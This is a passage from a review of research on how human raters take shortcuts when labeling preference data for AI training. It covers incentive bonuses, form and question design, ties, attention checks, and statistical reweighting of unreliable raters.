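Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make it easier to compare two long responses. Their interface breaks each response into short claims, fades claims that seem less relevant to the request, and links similar claims across the two responses. In a study with 160 online participants, it raised accuracy by 4.7% compared with an ordinary side-by-side display, and by 6.4% when participants were unsure of their answer.

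Participants took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface. This doesn't contradict satisficing theory, because people may be willing to do more of a task once it is easier. In that case, developers should not judge an interface by how much time it saves.

The improvement could also have come from reducing substitution. A list of short claims removes much of a response's tone and style, which is why Shi and colleagues say the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. That loss also gives raters less chance to mistake confidence for accuracy. To separate the two explanations, researchers could rewrite the claims in a confident or hesitant tone while keeping the layout. If the improvement came only from easier reading, it should remain when the tone changes.

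"Accuracy" in this study also means agreement with the labels that earlier crowdworkers gave the same responses. If those workers had favored confident answers, a participant who caught a mistake in one would have been scored as less accurate. Fading some claims also makes a false claim easier to miss if the software marks it as irrelevant.

### Bonuses

In the emissions experiment, the chance of a bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy. For workers who did not have to type corrections and saw correct figures first, the estimates in Beck's earlier analysis are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 3. This rules out a large benefit from that bonus, but not a small one.

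Beck reviews earlier studies of crowdworkers, which had mixed results. One found that paying for performance improved the work, while three others did not. Several found that higher fixed pay attracted more workers or got more work done without improving its quality. But workers on one online forum considered it more acceptable to rush through a badly paid task than a well-paid one, so very low pay may still make the work worse. Even the very large bonuses offered to students in Nairobi made little difference to errors on most judgment problems.

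There is little direct evidence on preference raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, paid 90 people to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons. They offered everyone a bonus worth half the base pay for answering two test questions correctly, so the study can't show whether the bonus improved anyone's work.

Such a bonus would discourage substitution only if some of the test questions were conflict items. Liu and colleagues wanted questions with clear answers, so they picked comparisons in which a reward model gave one response more than a 99.99% chance of being preferred. On comparisons this clear, the safer response will usually look safer too, so raters who substitute would usually still answer correctly.

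The form of the bonus may also matter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a company that checks $n$ of a rater's labels and pays according to the result. The company does worse than it would if it could observe the rater's care directly, but this loss shrinks as it checks more labels. With an all-or-nothing bonus, which gives the rater reason to do just enough to pass, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. By these formulas, going from 25 checked labels to 100 cuts the loss by about 58% in the first case and 75% in the second.

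This model treats a careless label as a coin flip, so it applies to strong satisficers who pick at random but not to raters who sincerely judge accuracy by tone.

### Why might a bonus not help?

The simplest explanation for the emissions experiment's result is that the bonus was too small. A worker with an average chance of reaching the top 10% could expect 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the basic pay. Workers also couldn't see how they ranked, so many may have assumed they had no chance. Typing a correction, by contrast, was certain to take effort right away. This could explain why workers responded to the extra typing but not to the bonus.

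Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been doing their best. Some wrote to say they enjoyed the task, and many took longer than the researchers expected. Accuracy also varied greatly between tables, which would not happen if most people were clicking without looking.

But the fastest workers may have had room to improve. In the earlier analysis, the odds of missing an error were 42–48% lower in each of the three slower quarters of workers than in the fastest quarter. The three slower quarters differed little from one another, so extra time would probably have done little for them. Nobody assigned people to work fast or slowly, though, so the fastest workers may also have been less able.

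The third possibility is that workers did not notice their errors, as attribute substitution predicts. The errors they missed support this explanation. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that appeared in the table and broke one of the task's rules about what to count.

Guessing would have caught half of these errors, so most workers were probably following the same misleading cue. They may have checked whether the figure matched the table instead of whether it satisfied the rules. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so workers didn't need outside knowledge to find them, though the rules may have been hard to apply. We would expect this pattern on conflict items, but it comes from very few tables.

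Lack of knowledge better explains the result for another table, where only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure. To recognize it as correct, workers had to know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, and a larger bonus would hardly have helped those who didn't.

Attitudes to AI also predicted who missed errors. About 1,200 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. More skeptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. In Beck's earlier analysis, people with more favorable attitudes had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure. But seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make workers more careful afterwards.

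Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the earlier analysis, the difference between the fastest workers and the rest was larger than the difference associated with attitudes, and so was one difference between ethnic groups. Attribute substitution and satisficing could both explain an effect of attitudes. A worker who trusts AI may answer "is the AI reliable?" instead of "is this figure right?", or may knowingly use that trust as a reason not to check.

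A better test of pay would offer a guaranteed amount for each error caught and deduct money for each correct figure rejected, so that workers don't reject everything. Researchers could vary the amount and include many errors of each type. If the original bonus was too small, larger payments should help workers catch more wrong digits and misplaced figures. If workers don't notice that they are checking the wrong thing, even large payments should do little to help them catch errors that break the rules, unless researchers also remind them to consult the rules. If neither the money nor the reminder helps, the task is probably too hard for them.

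## Which rules of question design carry over to rating tasks?

Pay and warnings can only change how hard raters try. Survey researchers have put at least as much work into the questions themselves, and some now recommend their rules to AI developers. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), lists seven "tested principles", including using clear terms, putting definitions on the screen and asking only one thing per question. These principles were tested in survey research, though, and raters may behave differently from survey respondents. Lambert still considers the influence of the interface an open question about preference data.

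### One question at a time

"Is this response accurate and polite?" leaves a rater with no good answer if the response is accurate but rude. Survey researchers call such questions double-barreled. A checklist causes a milder version of the problem, because respondents tend to tick the first one or two items that apply and give the rest little thought. According to Eckman and colleagues, a series of yes/no questions collects better data than a checklist because respondents must consider each item, but it also encourages them to say yes.

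Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested this on labels. They had 917 online workers judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and a tweet could contain both. Each worker used one of five versions of the form, chosen at random, and three workers judged each tweet in each version. The researchers then trained a small language model on each version's labels and measured how well it predicted labels from all five. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

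| Form | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
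| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Workers flagged the fewest tweets when the boxes for hate speech and offensive language were on one screen. Satisficing would explain this, because the hate speech box came first and a worker who ticked one box and moved on would often leave "offensive" blank. Offensive language did show the larger drop. But Kern and colleagues point out that seeing the boxes side by side may also lead people to focus on the difference between them and treat them as alternatives. They regret not including a sixth version with the boxes in reverse order, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

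The extra flags may not mean better labels, since nobody knows the right answer for these tweets and yes/no questions may simply have produced more yeses. The models trained on the labels provide some independent evidence. For offensive language, Kern and colleagues report that the one-screen labels produced the worst model on all the test sets, which included labels from the one-screen form. For hate speech, the one-screen model did better than one of the others and worse than three. The researchers conclude that no version was clearly best. Eckman and colleagues later cited the experiment as a clear example of a survey finding that carries over to labeling, which was right for offensive language but too confident for hate speech.

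Going through all the tweets twice has its own drawback, because workers gave each label less often when it came in the second round (54.4% against 59.0% for offensive language, 31.8% against 33.5% for hate speech). Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

### Follow-up questions that depend on the answer

An earlier experiment seemed to show that the order of the two questions matters a great deal. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) had 1,007 people label the same 20 tweets to examine how the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels. Kern and colleagues report the main results, from which the last column is calculated by subtraction.

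| Form | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The design of the forms may explain this. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides on the experiment, shows that the second question appeared only after certain answers. When the hate speech question came first, a "yes" ended the work on that tweet and a "no" brought up the question about offensive language. When the offensive language question came first, a "no" ended the work and a "yes" brought up the question about hate speech. In both versions, people gave more of the answer that ended the work. Motivated misreporting predicts this pattern, as it does for the workers who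 accepted wrong emissions figures when rejecting one meant typing a correction.

The 2023 experiment supports this reading. Everyone answered both questions, whatever they said to the first, and reversing the two screens changed the share of hate speech labels by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 points in 2022. The tweets were different, so the comparison is loose. Some people in 2022 may also have found a tweet hateful but not offensive, which they could not record when the question about offense came first.

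For preference forms, the practical advice is to ask about accuracy and tone separately, and to ask both questions about every pair.

### Why not split everything?

Even if separate questions help, the most direct test so far counts against replacing "which response is better?" with a list of criteria. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to evaluate AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers that differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, decisiveness and nuance, so they knew the intended order without relying on anyone's rating.

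For some tasks, a lawyer scored the three answers one at a time against a rubric of specific points that legal experts had written for that task. For others, the lawyer saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer chosen or scored higher (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | .908 | .150 |
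| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The two correlations overstate the gap for any one lawyer because they pool everyone's judgments on a task. With about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels, the majority is right about 93% of the time if each vote is right 66.9% of the time, and about 64% of the time if each vote is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 29.

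A rubric resembles the weighted additive rule that Shah and Oppenheimer use as their benchmark for laborious decisions, except that the rubric's author chooses the considerations and weights in advance. It works only if it lists whatever makes one answer better than another. Here it mostly didn't, since answers from different quality levels earned the same points on about three-quarters of the individual criteria. Experienced lawyers may recognize a persuasive analysis without being able to list what makes it persuasive, or these particular rubrics may have been a poor match for the qualities the researchers had varied. Either explanation fits the data, but the second would make the result weaker evidence for direct comparison.

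The lawyers may also have taken a shortcut by favoring longer answers. Better answers were usually longer, and two minutes is not much time to compare two pieces of legal work, even for someone who has already seen one of them in an earlier pair. To test this, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer in 300 comparisons so that the other answer became the longer one, and had lawyers judge again. Assuming that extra length helps a good answer as much as lack of length hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the overall figure would leave a success rate of about 56% (50 + 0.34 × 16.9), barely above the rubrics' 54%.

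That calculation probably underrates direct comparison. A legal analysis that covers more edge cases has to be longer, so the calculation removes some real quality, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. Still, it means that the method's speed and much of its success could come from attribute substitution, with length as the heuristic attribute. The same habit would push the lawyers toward the worse answer whenever the better one was shorter.

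The experiment also changed two things at once. Lawyers using rubrics scored one answer at a time on separate criteria, while the others compared two answers and gave an overall verdict. People tend to compare two things more reliably than they score one on its own, so the comparison group's advantage may have little to do with whether the judgment was split into criteria. Two more groups would separate the effects, one giving single answers an overall score and the other comparing pairs criterion by criterion.

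The multilingual PRIMEAPE dataset used the last of these formats, and its raters did not always judge the criteria separately. For French, Mikhailov and colleagues report the same share of ties for relevance as for overall quality (4.9%), and written reasons of almost the same average length (52.8 and 52.7 tokens, or word fragments). The raters seem to have given much the same answer to both questions, perhaps with the same text. They called between 89% and 99% of the pairs tied on the other three criteria. They may have decided that only relevance distinguished the responses, or they may have answered one question and copied the result. In English, 52.4% of pairs were tied on relevance and only 13.8% overall, so those raters evidently treated them as different questions.

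The legal and tweet experiments are compatible because their designers wanted different things. Kern and colleagues needed separate answers about hate speech and offensive language. Yang and colleagues wanted a single verdict, and a rubric splits that verdict into parts that must then be recombined. Developers who care about accuracy should ask raters about it, since raters forming an overall impression may hardly consider it. But if they want an overall verdict, they shouldn't assume that adding up scores on criteria will give them a better one.

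### "Don't know"

Survey researchers disagree about whether a "no opinion" option encourages satisficing, as Krosnick suspects it does. If it has this effect in rating tasks, raters who are given a "don't know" button should press it often.

In the 2022 tweet experiment, half of the participants had that button. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the button didn't change the overall distribution of labels. Eckman and colleagues also describe a study of a harder task, in which people marked how things mentioned in a text relate to each other and could flag their labels as uncertain. They used the flag more in some genres than in others, and a model trained to do the task did poorly on the same genres, which suggests the flags reflected real difficulty. Eckman and colleagues tentatively conclude that such an option is informative and doesn't encourage satisficing.

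The low figure offers limited reassurance, because a tweet takes seconds to judge and someone who wanted to avoid thinking about it could choose "neither" as quickly as "don't know". "Don't know" will be more tempting when the alternative is to read a thousand words and look up a medical claim. It will also more often be the honest answer, because a rater without medical training may be unable to say which of two diagnoses is correct. An experiment that randomly gave the option to some preference raters and withheld it from others would settle this, but nobody seems to have run one.

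*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tested a more elaborate form, based on mathematics that represents hesitation separately from preference. Raters using it agreed with one another more and took 15.7% less time than raters who simply chose between two responses. But only five raters used each form, so one or two quick or unusual people could account for the differences, and it is hard to see why a more complicated form would be faster.

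### Ties

Many preference forms offer a tie option instead of "don't know", and people choose it far more often than they choose "don't know". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looked at chatbot arenas, websites where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. It found that 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were for "both are bad", so more than a third of votes did not pick a winner.

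A tie is a judgment about the responses, unlike "don't know", which describes the rater. A rater who has read both responses and found them equally good should choose a tie, but the option is also convenient for a rater who has read neither. If ties came mostly from raters avoiding work, they should be common on difficult requests and depend little on how similar the responses are.

The arena data point the other way:

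- *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the more evenly matched two models were, the more often people called their answers tied (a correlation of −.575 between the tie rate and the winner's margin).
- In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between different sizes of one, compared with 35% for unrelated models.
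- *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty of the requests in 3,000 arena votes. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the very easiest requests, where almost any model can answer well, and no more likely than usual on the hard ones.

So most ties on these sites probably reflect similar answers. Arena voters are volunteers, though, and can leave without voting when a comparison looks like too much work. Paid raters usually have to submit something, so they are more tempted to choose a tie to avoid the work.

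Raters' habits can also affect how often they choose a tie. In PRIMEAPE, the share of ties on truthfulness ranged from 28% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Since 15 people covered all seven languages, one or two raters who chose a tie unless they saw a glaring error could have produced much of the gap. It may also be that the models were about equally truthful in Spanish but not in Yoruba.

Designers can also nearly eliminate ties. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), 35 people compared tutoring dialogues on four qualities, with instructions to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five raters in the published results chose it 5 times in 600 judgments. They may not have seen a difference in all of the other 595. A rater who has to pick between two equally good responses will choose by chance or by some minor cue. If most raters break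 ties in favor of the longer response, the reward model will learn from those pairs to prefer longer responses.

Developers who collect ties must decide how to count them. Suppose 45 of 100 raters prefer A, 35 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. Dropping the ties puts A's support at 56%, and giving each side half of them puts it at 55%. This small difference affects how many judgments a developer needs, because that number grows with the inverse square of the margin. For one of the closer matchups in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, dropping ties implied that 186 judgments would reliably identify the better model, while counting them as half votes implied 300.

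A form could reduce the ambiguity by offering "about equally good", "both bad" and "I can't judge this" as separate answers. A reward model could learn from the first two, and the third would show which items need a specialist.

### The order of items

A mildly rude post looks worse after a string of polite ones than after a string of slurs. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and earlier survey questions affect later answers in many similar ways. The 2022 tweet experiment found a large contrast effect. People labeled the same middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after more hateful ones. Fatigue can't explain the difference, because the middling tweets came second in both orders.

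Showing each rater the items in a different random order turns the order effect into noise that a majority vote can reduce, as shuffling left and right does, but doesn't remove it. Random order conflicts with active learning, which saves money by having an algorithm pick the items the model would gain most from and send those to raters next. Eckman and colleagues know of no research that balances the two. Preference raters have a second response on the screen for comparison, so the previous item may matter less to them, but randomizing takes so little effort that developers don't need to wait for proof that it helps.

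The same reasoning applies to the form as a whole. Kern and colleagues found that none of their five versions was clearly best, so they suggest collecting labels with several to keep any single layout from shaping the entire dataset.

### Wording and definitions

The survey rule is to use plain words that everyone understands in the same way. Eckman and colleagues recommend an eighth-grade reading level or lower, and the 2026 short course allows tenth grade. Neither cites a test of reading level on raters. The rule may matter less for raters, since simplifying the question doesn't simplify the responses they read. A plain word such as "helpful" can also still be vague.

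More specific wording seems to change preferences, though the evidence comes from a game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. One route might collect more points in the stretch shown while the other made better progress toward the destination. Each participant answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

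Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices slightly but significantly toward the route with more points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people asked only for a preference already leaned that way. Each version had only nine participants, so the results are fragile.

In a follow-up that involved chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make people consider how well each route turned out and where it left the vehicle. The only significant change was toward judging the quality of the decisions, which another version of the question was meant to encourage. Even carefully chosen wording did not have the intended effect, which is a good reason to test a question before collecting thousands of answers to it.

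The usual remedy for a vague word is to define it, and survey researchers advise putting the definition in the question itself because respondents rarely click on a link or hover over a word to see one, especially when they think they already know what the word means. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean friendly has no reason to look it up, so an optional definition will mostly reach people who already had doubts. The InstructGPT form put extra information for three of its questions behind links or pop-ups.

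No one appears to have tested whether moving a definition into the question improves labels. The emissions experiment suggests that keeping a definition on the screen isn't enough, since workers missed most violations of rules that were always in view. The definition may have to be part of the question, as in "Which response contains fewer false statements, whatever its tone?" That wording would also remind raters not to judge by tone.

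Longer training is an alternative to a definition, but it can tire people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some people to add up the points on each route and others to work out how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. Both lessons changed people's choices in the same game. In a new game, only the easier rule, adding up points, still had an effect, and people who had learned the harder rule reported more trouble concentrating.

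### Examples and trial runs

Examples in a survey question remind people of things they might forget, but they also narrow what people think of. If a question about food lists only common items, respondents tend to leave out less common ones. Labelers likewise rely too much on the examples in their instructions, according to research that Eckman and colleagues cite, and this can make a model look better than it is. A model that learns the pattern in the examples will do well on test items that share it.

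Preference guidelines could have the same effect by making one attribute more accessible than the others. If every example of an unhelpful response is a refusal, raters may watch for refusals and overlook a false claim in a cooperative answer. Designers can vary the examples, include conflict items, and explain why the tempting answer should be rated lower. It is unknown whether this would change preference labels.

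Survey organizations often spend weeks or months testing a questionnaire before they use it. In cognitive interviews, they check whether people understand each question as its writers intended. They then run the survey on a small group and look at response times and the number of "don't know" answers. This trial is more likely than the interviews to uncover satisficing, particularly if it includes some repeated pairs and conflict items. People explaining their thinking to an interviewer are probably making more effort than usual.

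Eckman and colleagues recommend such testing for labeling tasks based on experience with surveys, not trials with raters. A simple trial could give some raters the original guidelines and others the revised ones, then have specialists check both sets of labels. AI companies may have run experiments like this privately. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a kind of survey, read OpenAI's public reports and documentation since 2017 and found that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate it properly.

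| Rule | Evidence from labeling and rating | Verdict for preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about separate attributes separately | More flags; better models for offensive language, mixed results for hate speech | Transfers in part |
| Ask the same questions whatever the answer | People favored answers that ended the item | Probably transfers |
| Split an overall verdict into criteria | Lawyers recovered the intended order better by direct comparison, partly through length | Fails in the one direct test |
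| Leave out "don't know" to prevent satisficing | Under 3% chose it, on short tweets | No support so far; untested on long responses |
| Leave out ties to prevent satisficing | Volunteers' ties cluster on similar models and easy requests | Fails for volunteers; untested for paid raters |
| Randomize the order of items | Same tweets labeled hateful 51% or 33% of the time, depending on what came before | Transfers |
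| Use plain, specific wording | Small and partly unintended shifts in a grid game | Specific wording barely tested; reading level untested |
| Put definitions in the question | No direct test | Untested |
| Choose examples that don't narrow attention | Labelers rely too heavily on examples | Transfers to labeling; untested for preferences |
| Test the questions before use | No direct test | Untested, but cheap |

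## Can shortcuts be detected and discounted after the labels are collected?

After the labels are collected, a developer can no longer improve the question, but can still remove labels that look careless or give them less weight in training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments (about 16%) because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Survey researchers have long screened respondents in similar ways, mostly to find people who aren't paying attention.

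### Screening tools

The simplest attention check is an instructed item, such as "Choose yellow below". Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, proposed detecting satisficing with a harder version that buries the instruction in a longer text. The University of Michigan describes one that showed people a list of sports to choose from, while the text above told them to click "other" and type "I read the instructions".

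Known-answer items look like the rest of the task, but the designers already know which response is better. Software can also keep paradata, which are records of how someone answered, such as time on each screen and mouse movements.

| Tool | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed item | Raters who don't read the question | Anyone who reads it |
| Clear-cut known-answer item | Random clicking, misunderstanding the task | Raters whose shortcut also gives the right answer |
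| Known-answer conflict item | Reliance on the cue the designers had in mind | Reliance on some other cue |
| Response time | Answers too fast for reading | Slow but careless answers |
| Mouse and keystroke records | Skipped text, pasted answers | Raters who read everything and judge the wrong attribute |
| Repeated item | Random answers | Stable habits |

Liu and colleagues compared known-answer items with instructed items in their experiment, in which 90 raters chose the safer of two responses. Half of the raters got two known-answer items. The other half got the same two items with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Raters who got both known-answer items right matched the expected answers on 92.2% of their other choices, compared with 81.1% for raters who missed at least one. For the instructed items, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The known-answer items separated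 good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but with 45 raters per version, this advantage could easily be due to chance.

One of the instructed items was also flawed. The request was for ways to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and the added sentence told raters to select the response that explained how. The other response advised against doing so, so a rater who carefully chose the safer response, as the task required, would have failed the check.

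Raters can also pass checks by having a chatbot do the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) points out that language models can answer typical attention checks, and recommends recording keystrokes to catch raters who use these models. Recording keystrokes will help less with preference labels, because raters only click unless the form also asks for written reasons. Blocking copy and paste may lower data quality, as it did among workers on Mechanical Turk.

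A check may also change how people answer later questions. In one of the studies the University of Michigan describes, people who took the sports check before the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, scored higher on the test than people who took the check afterwards. Hauser et al. (2016) made the same comparison using survey questions known to produce satisficing and context effects, and found no change, even though their study had at least an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing two responses for accuracy partly resembles both tasks, so it is hard to say whether a check would make raters more reflective.

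### How well do attention checks measure attention?

*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyzed a survey experiment that gave the same people four attention checks. In one, people were asked for their favorite color but told to select both red and green. Depending on the check, 69% to 81% of people passed, and the correlations between checks were only .41 to .47.

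Two of the attention checks each had a pass rate of 81%, and their results correlated at .44. It follows that about 89% of people who passed one check also passed the other, and about 45% of people who failed one still passed the other. Dropping everyone who failed a single check would therefore remove many people who were attentive at other times.

Nakamura and Imai propose a correction that needs three checks. Let $q$ be the share of people who are attentive, and let $d_j$ be how much more often attentive people pass check $j$ than inattentive people do. If the checks are related only because they all depend on attention, then the covariance between any two of them is

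$$\text{Cov}(j,k) = d_j\, d_k\, q(1-q).$$

Two checks give one equation with three unknowns, which isn't enough to solve for $q$, the share of people who are attentive. Adding a third check gives three equations with four unknowns, and the share of people who pass all three checks supplies the fourth equation. Researchers can then solve for $q$ without knowing who was attentive. If they also assume that an experiment has no average effect on inattentive people, they can divide the overall effect by $q$ to get the effect among attentive people.

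In the reanalyzed experiment, 376 people read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasized either public safety or free speech. Support for allowing the rally was 36 percentage points lower among those who read the public safety version. The difference was 40 points among people who passed all four checks, and the corrected estimate for attentive people was 48 points, though the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. In a second experiment, 66% of people passed all three comprehension checks, but the corrected estimate was that about 84% had understood the material, so requiring a perfect score would have been too strict.

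The correction doesn't work if something other than inattention makes people fail multiple checks. For example, an attentive person who always skips long instructions might fail two checks for that reason. The correction also estimates only how many people were attentive, so a developer can't use it to decide whose labels to drop.

The same reasoning can remove the effect of random clicking from a set of votes. Suppose a quarter of raters click at random and 60% of all raters choose response A. Then the share of attentive raters who choose A is

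$$\frac{0.60 - 0.25 \times 0.5}{0.75} \approx 63\%.$$

Removing random guesses widens the winning answer's margin without changing which answer wins. This is a good correction if attentive raters are usually right. In the tone crowd from the earlier illustrative model, 35% of votes on conflict items are right and 10% of judgments are guesses. Removing the guesses lowers the share of right votes to 33%, because the guesses were right half the time, more often than the other votes.

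### Attentive raters who judge the wrong attribute

A rater who reads every word but mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will follow an instructed item, get clear-cut known-answer items right, and have normal reading times and mouse movements. Repeating items won't expose this rater either. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare checking a rater's labels against an expert's with checking whether raters agree with themselves, and favor a version of the second method because expert checks can require many samples. But someone who always goes by tone is very consistent, so removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, would keep this person in the pool.

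Only conflict items can expose the habit. Choosing known-answer items by a reward model's certainty, as Liu and colleagues did, tends to leave them out. In the illustrative model, a reward model trained on the tone crowd's labels gives the better response a 95% chance of winning when it is also the confident one. On conflict items, where the worse response is the confident one, it gives the worse response a 65% chance. Picking the most certain comparisons would therefore select no conflict items. People who can check the facts have to write or choose these items, and they must already suspect which cue is misleading raters.

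### Giving unreliable raters less weight

Instead of dropping a rater, a developer can make their labels count for less. The usual method adds a number, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

A rater with a high β nearly always chooses the response with the higher score, and a rater with a β of zero chooses at random. The table shows how β affects a single label in favor of A. The last column shows how strongly the label pushes the two scores apart in training if they start out equal, which is β/2.

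| β | Chance of choosing A if it scores 1 point higher | Push toward A from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

Lowering β can reduce a label's effect to zero, but it never turns a vote for A into a vote for B. This works for raters who guess, because their labels contain no information. But raters who share a misleading cue are wrong more often than chance on conflict items, so ignoring their labels prevents some damage but doesn't recover the right answer.

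A negative β would reverse a label. A model that allowed negative values could identify a lone rater who keeps choosing the worse response, but only because that rater disagrees with everyone else. Disagreement is less useful for detecting raters who share a cue, since they mostly agree with each other.

The same problem affects how developers estimate β. According to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013 to estimate item quality and rater reliability together. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a later method that gives each rater a precision, which works like β. The method repeatedly gives more weight to raters whose choices fit the current scores, then updates the scores, until the weights and scores settle. If most raters go by tone, the scores will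 partly follow tone, and raters who check facts will look unreliable. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates reliability for people who compare emotional content, rightly cautions that the result is a model's estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy.

Lowering β for every rater can widen the score gap in favor of a wrong response. Suppose 65% of raters choose a response that is confident but wrong. With β at 1, a gap of 0.62 points fits this result. With β at 0.5 for every rater, the gap has to be 1.24 points, because noisier raters would need a bigger difference to reach the same 65%. A low β weakens a label only if other labels have a higher β.

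A developer might instead try to sort raters into hidden groups, such as those who go by tone and those who check facts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three responses, not just choices between pairs. Even if the developer could separate the groups, their labels wouldn't show which one was judging accuracy.

### Varying the weight from label to label

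Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β. An AI judge looks at the question, the two responses and the choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With the values the researchers used for their larger dataset ($k = 30$, $\theta = 0.4$), a label with a bias score of 0.3 gets a β of about 0.95, and one with a score of 0.5 gets about 0.05.

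This can overturn a biased majority without reversing any single label. If three raters choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, the correct answer wins when its β is more than three times as large as each of theirs. In this example it is about 20 times as large. But the method needs at least one rater to have chosen correctly, on this item or on similar ones, so that it has a correct choice to give more weight to.

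The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. No human raters took part. For each question, the researchers created three labels that favored the biased answer and one that favored the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a small language model, which they tested on 2,900 new questions from the larger dataset.

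| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| β varied by label | 67.6% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as fixing it at 1, as we would expect if changing everyone's weight equally can't change which answer wins. With five biased labels for every correct one, the method with variable β still reached 53.5%.

In a test on the smaller dataset, the improvement came from letting β depend on whether the chosen answer was biased, which got the model to 54.6% right. When β depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the model got 9.4% right, about the same as with a fixed β. There were only 21 test questions, but the difference is large and makes sense, because discounting a whole item weakens its correct and incorrect labels equally. A developer who gave less weight to every comparison between a confident and a hesitant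 response would also weaken the correct labels along with the incorrect ones.

The method therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. It rose by at most one point for the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate. The researchers also used 20 examples per type with known answers to reverse the judge's scores where it was systematically wrong, so the information about which answer was right came from outside the raters' labels.

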